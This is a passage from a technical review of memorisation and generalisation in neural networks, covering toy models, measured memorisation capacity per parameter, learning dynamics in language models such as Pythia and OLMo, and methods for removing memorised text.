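The toy models' best-supported assumption is that a few directions determine the output. Morwani and colleagues needed at most 200 of 2,048 directions to account for most predictions, even in the fixed-feature regime. But a large network had already learned those 2,048 features from ImageNet, so the result doesn't show that a few directions in pixel space would be enough. The toy models also assume that the remaining directions carry no information about the label, but the accuracy of the second networks contradicts this. A trained network's signal subspace contains the directions the network uses, which may be only some of those that carry information about the label.

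Real images violate the assumption of isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction. According to Melamed and colleagues, 98 of the 3,072 pixel dimensions of CIFAR-10 hold 90% of the variance. Isotropic noise would train the weights a little in every direction, so a model that assumes it can't include the untrained, leftover weights that make networks easy to fool. But real images vary slightly in most directions, so the leftover weights in networks trained on them may be less extreme than in the theory.

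The same figure rules out near-orthogonal examples, at least for raw pixels. If 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, the cosine of the angle between two CIFAR-10 images is typically at least about √(0.9²/98) ≈ 0.09. The theorem on XOR clusters requires d to exceed about n⁵, which for 50,000 examples limits the cosine to at most about 10⁻⁹. Even with random signs, 50,000 overlaps of 0.09 add up to about 20, compared with 1 for an example's own term, so the one-step memorisation of Xu and colleagues would fail here.

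A deep network may still represent its examples along separate directions in weight space, which has many more dimensions. The evidence for this is mixed, because noise images relied on directions that photographs hardly use but shared those directions with one another. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine leading directions of a single noise image, accuracy on all 500 noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while test accuracy on photographs fell by only about one percentage point.

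Two-layer models have only one hidden layer that can separate signal from noise, but measurements in deeper networks suggest that the separation depends on the layer. Memorised noise images were separable in the first layer of the ResNet-20 but not in the last, whereas the vision transformer showed a strong separation in its last layer. The networks, the kind of noise and the measurements all differed, so it isn't clear which explains the contrast. Bernstein and colleagues also caution that the pattern across layers may change in larger networks.

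Most toy networks learn a single task, so any weights that do not serve it are either leftovers or memorised detail. In a network that learns several tasks, weights that do not serve one task may serve another. Merullo and colleagues found that removing low-curvature directions from a language model with 7 billion parameters reduced verbatim recitation of training text, but also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts. A skill that only a small part of the data requires can have as little average curvature as a memorised example, so low curvature alone is not enough to distinguish them.

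## Language models

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Every token in its training text serves as a label, and few of these labels are wrong in the way a flipped label is, so it is harder to say what counts as noise. No general rule yields a phone number or the date of a battle, so a model can only store them. Yet a user may well want the date, and would be alarmed to get a stranger's phone number.

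Whether a detail carries information about other examples doesn't settle the matter. The date appears in many documents, so learning it from one helps to predict the others, while the phone number may appear only once. Many facts lie in between. Feldman's argument that memorising rare cases can improve accuracy applies to these facts, but we can't tell from accuracy on new text which of them people want a model to recall.

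Large language models are also usually not overparameterised in the sense used so far. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. If those tokens were random, the model could fit only a tiny fraction of them.

### Counting memorised bits

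Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by compression. A model that gives a text the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so predictable text needs fewer bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of that kind of data. The *unintended memorisation* of a text is

log₂ ( max(p_trained, p_reference) / p_reference ),

which is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference. If the reference needs 100 bits for a sentence and the trained model needs 30, the trained model has memorised 70 bits. If the trained model needs 100 bits or more, it has memorised nothing. The rest of what the trained model knows about the text counts as generalisation. A model that correctly completes a sum from its training text may not have memorised it, since a good reference model could complete the sum too.

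For ordinary text, the result depends on the choice of reference. Random strings avoid this problem because their true distribution is known and there is nothing to generalise. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so a token contains 11 bits and a string 704. They trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sets of different sizes and added up the memorised bits. The total rose with the size of the training set, then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models did not use most of the added precision for storage.

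Morris and colleagues used their largest models, with about 1.5 billion parameters, for a different test and did not measure their capacity. If the same rate of 3.6 bits per parameter holds, such a model can store 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. Its weights take up 3 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so memorised data would fill less than a quarter of that space. The model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.002 bits for each token in its roughly 7 terabytes of training text.

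The number of bits a transformer stores per parameter is uncertain. Song and Ye's small arithmetic transformers stored about 0.8. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found 0.5 to 1 for random binary sequences. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study of invented biographies found 2 bits when the model saw each fact 1,000 times but 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times, so training time affects the estimate.

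Basareh and colleagues also question whether capacity grows in proportion to size. They searched for the best training settings at each size and found that the width needed to memorise n random facts grew only with log n, for n between 45 and 49,920. However, their main parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds one vector for every entity and relation and grew with the number of facts. The result therefore concerns only the rest of the network and is compatible with a fixed limit on capacity per parameter for the network as a whole.

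### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments on deduplicated web text. Test loss got worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and improved rapidly once the training set exceeded it. This is double descent again, over the amount of data instead of the number of epochs. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to save space by using what the examples have in common.

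They also gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the rest. After training on a very small set, the models completed every passage. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for passages the models had never seen. Reproducing a passage therefore does not prove that a model has stored it.

Morris and colleagues used the models with 1.5 billion parameters to test *membership inference*, which uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in its training set. From smaller models, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three training-set sizes, where 0.5 means random guessing, and observed 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. Their formula predicts a score of 0.5 for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as current models are. This prediction applies to an average passage in text without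 duplicates, and may not hold for a passage that appears hundreds of times.

An older toy model shows what such a switch from examples to shared patterns can look like inside a network. Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic trained a network to compress 10,000 features into two numbers and reconstruct them (*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, 2023). Each feature was present in one example in a thousand. When trained on few examples, the network placed the examples at the corners of a regular polygon in its two-dimensional hidden layer. When trained on many, it placed five of the features at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Test loss had a bump between the two regimes, although the data contained no label noise.

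Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the result but found that the network switched to features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. In further experiments, the switch happened once each feature had appeared about ten times, regardless of how rare the features were. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, that example took the place of one of the five features. Henighan and colleagues left open whether real models behave like this. The bump that Morris and colleagues found on web text fits the toy model, but they did not examine the hidden layers.

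### Rules and facts in one network

English speakers need to know both the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the exception that turns "go" into "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a simple problem in which a network has to learn both a rule and exceptions to it.

The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers. With probability 1 − ε, the label is the sign of w⋆·x, where w⋆ is a hidden direction. With probability ε, the label is +1 or −1 at random with equal probability, which represents an isolated fact. On average, half of the random labels agree with the rule, so the training set looks exactly like one with a fraction r = ε/2 of flipped labels. The only difference is the scoring, which requires the network to follow the rule on new inputs and also to return the random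 labels on the training inputs that had them.

A linear classifier that has learned the rule perfectly gets half of the facts wrong. A kernel method can do better, as the squared-loss case shows. In high dimensions, any two inputs are nearly at right angles, and the kernel's similarity between them is, apart from a constant, μ₁² times their dot product divided by d. An input's similarity to itself has an additional term, μ⋆². The kernel therefore acts like a linear model with separate storage for each training example, much like the "own term" that let the XOR-cluster networks memorise every label in one step.

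For a very wide network with random features, μ₁ measures the straight-line part of the activation function and μ⋆ the curved part. If training has no explicit penalty on large weights, the stores absorb whatever the linear part leaves unexplained, and the network recalls every fact. The ratio μ⋆²/μ₁² also acts as a penalty on the linear part. If it is too small, the linear part bends to fit the random labels, and if it is too large, the linear part learns too little of the rule. Farné and colleagues derived the best value,

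μ⋆²/μ₁² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

which is about 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are facts. It does not depend on the number of examples.

Common activation functions have smaller ratios. An explicit penalty can compensate for this and restore the best accuracy on the rule, but the network's output on a training example is then a mixture of the stored label and the linear part's prediction. The formulas give the following mixtures at ε = 0.1.

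| Activation | μ⋆²/μ₁² | Share of the stored label in the output |
|---|---|---|
| erf (a smooth S-curve) | 0.09 | 10% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 39% |
| sign (a step) | 0.57 | 61% |
| best ratio | 0.94 | 100% |

With about 2.2 examples per dimension, all four reach 20.8% error on the rule, close to the best possible 20.1%. They have the same test error but differ greatly in how many facts they recall. Overparameterisation helps with recall because networks of limited width need enough random features to store every fact.

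These kernels still learn the rule slowly. With 100 times as much data, their error eventually falls by a factor of 10, while the error of the best possible method falls by a factor of 100. It is not known whether a network with trained features could match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

Farné and colleagues compared random and trained features on photographs, giving cats and dogs their correct labels and 1,228 cars random ones. With random features, the output layer that classified new cats and dogs best failed to reproduce many of the cars' labels. With features from a trained four-layer convolutional network, the best output layer reproduced all of them. This task is easier than the theoretical model's in one respect, because a network can distinguish a car from a cat, whereas nothing in the theoretical model distinguishes a fact from an example of the rule. They have not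 tested a language model.

### Which comes first

Networks usually learned shared patterns before exceptions when trained on image labels, but often memorised first when trained on modular addition. Results for language models are also mixed.

Morris and colleagues describe models as memorising until their capacity is full and only then beginning to generalise. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, dispute this. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Each sentence has six tokens, and the grammar allows two orders of the categories. A model that has learned nothing needs 6 log₂ 60 ≈ 35.4 bits to encode a sentence. One that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorised no training sentences needs 1 + 6 log₂ 10 ≈ 20.9 bits. If a model needs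 fewer bits than that for its training sentences, it must have memorised something about them.

At first, the number of bits fell towards 20.9 for both training sentences and new ones. Later, the two larger models, especially the largest, went below 20.9 on the training sentences and got worse on new ones. The smallest model stayed close to the grammar throughout a million steps.

The studies disagree partly because Morris and colleagues mainly compare models trained on different amounts of data, while Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott follow single models through training. A model could learn the grammar early in training and still end up memorising a data set that fits within its capacity. The artificial grammar is also very simple, and the models saw every training sentence more than a hundred times.

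*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies the memorisation of real text in Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved during training. It counts a passage as memorised if the final model, given the first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages are called *recited* if they appear more than five times in the training data and *recollected* if they are rarer.

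In the model with 1 billion parameters, the loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on comparable passages after about 256 steps. For recollected passages, this happened after about 1,000 steps, still within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at around the same time, so memorisation and simple generalisation developed together. Eichin and colleagues describe a first phase, up to about step 5,000, in which both emerge, and a second, up to about step 20,000, in which the mechanisms settle. After that, training mostly refines and maintains what has already been memorised.

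They also compared the direction in weight space that would improve the prediction of a passage with the direction in which the other training data moved the weights. For recollected passages, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so later training hardly disturbed the memory. For recited passages, they were partly opposed, so other text kept overwriting the memory and repetition had to restore it. The result for recollected passages resembles what happens in the XOR-cluster networks, which store exceptions at right angles to the signal, but the result for recited passages does not. Both results rest on only 32 passages of each kind and on simulated training steps, which were used because the original records lack some of the information needed to reconstruct the real ones.

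*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether there is a lasting order. It tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, another open model, with prompts in which a shallow pattern competes with the correct answer. In one test, the answers to three sums are 1, 2 and 3, and the answer to the next is 8. A model that continues the pattern answers 4. The version with 32 billion parameters got 81% of these tests right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable.

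A single training step did not change the behaviour, and averaging several checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which one dominates. They did not identify those mechanisms inside the model. Most of the shallow patterns resemble misleading cues more than memorised examples, so the results bear more on which features a model uses than on how much it has memorised.

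### The effect of scale

Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text, even a random sequence of 100 bits. This does not obviously follow from their greater capacity. They trained transformers on 100,000 such sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others. The models learned the rarer sequences later, but after fewer presentations of each. In the 12-layer models, the k-th most common sequence needed a number of presentations proportional to k^(−0.7), so the 1,000th needed about 25 times fewer than the 10th. In larger models, the trend extended to rarer sequences.

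The models had learned how to memorise. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences halfway through training, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, could then learn some new sequences after seeing them once. Its attention layer, which collects information from earlier tokens, had learned to represent sequences in a way that made them easy to tell apart, while the fully connected layers stored the sequences. Putting the old fully connected layers back into the final model restored part of its memory of the first set. A network can therefore learn reusable features from pure noise, although the features in this experiment were useful only for memorising more noise.

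The evidence from real text is mixed. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that larger Pythia models memorise faster but are slower to extend what they have learned to related categories. Eichin and colleagues, also using Pythia, found that larger models forget less, but found no gain in memorisation speed. The results may differ because the first study gave the models new text after their original training, while the second tracked passages from that training. In tests by Wen and colleagues, larger models avoided shallow patterns more often, but on harder tasks they switched back and forth just as smaller models did on easy ones.

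*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. It lists predicting which passages a model will memorise as an open problem.

### Removing memorised text

Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature directions from three layers of the language model OLMo 2, and the damage varied greatly from task to task. They had estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens.

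| Task | Accuracy after the edit, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit also worked on memorised quotations that were not used to choose it. The model reproduced 16% of them afterwards, compared with 60% after a rival method trained on examples of memorised text. General performance fell somewhat, because the model's next-token predictions on ordinary text became less certain.

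The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest city in each country barely changed. The edit thus separates knowledge by how common it is, not by whether its recall is wanted. In a vision transformer where the memorised labels were almost all wrong, the same method raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

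The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised such sums, or it may have calculated them with a precise mechanism that little else in the training data uses. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which. The modular-addition networks show that the second explanation is possible, since their rule depended on only a few directions. Merullo and colleagues caution that deleted memories may return with further training.

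### Tested and untested predictions

The idea that shared structure and memorised detail lie in different directions has had the most direct tests at this scale. Results from passages in Pythia and edits to OLMo 2 partly support it, but frequently repeated passages and arithmetic are exceptions. Test loss on web text supports the predicted switch from storing examples to sharing patterns, but only in models far smaller than current ones. None of these studies looked for the polygons of stored examples that Henighan and colleagues found.

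The theorems' numerical thresholds remain untested in language models. Calculating n‖μ‖⁴/d requires knowing the signal direction and the strength of the noise, which nobody can specify for ordinary text. Testing the advantage of learned features over fixed ones would require training a fixed-feature counterpart of a language model on the same data, which none of these studies did. The best ratio of Farné and colleagues has been checked only roughly, on photographs.

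Most results on benign overfitting also assume that the network fits every training example, which a model with 1,900 training tokens per parameter cannot do. These results should apply more directly to fine-tuning, where a large model trains further on a small data set that it can fit completely. Researchers could plant a known share of false answers in such a data set, then measure how many of them the model repeats and how well it answers new questions.
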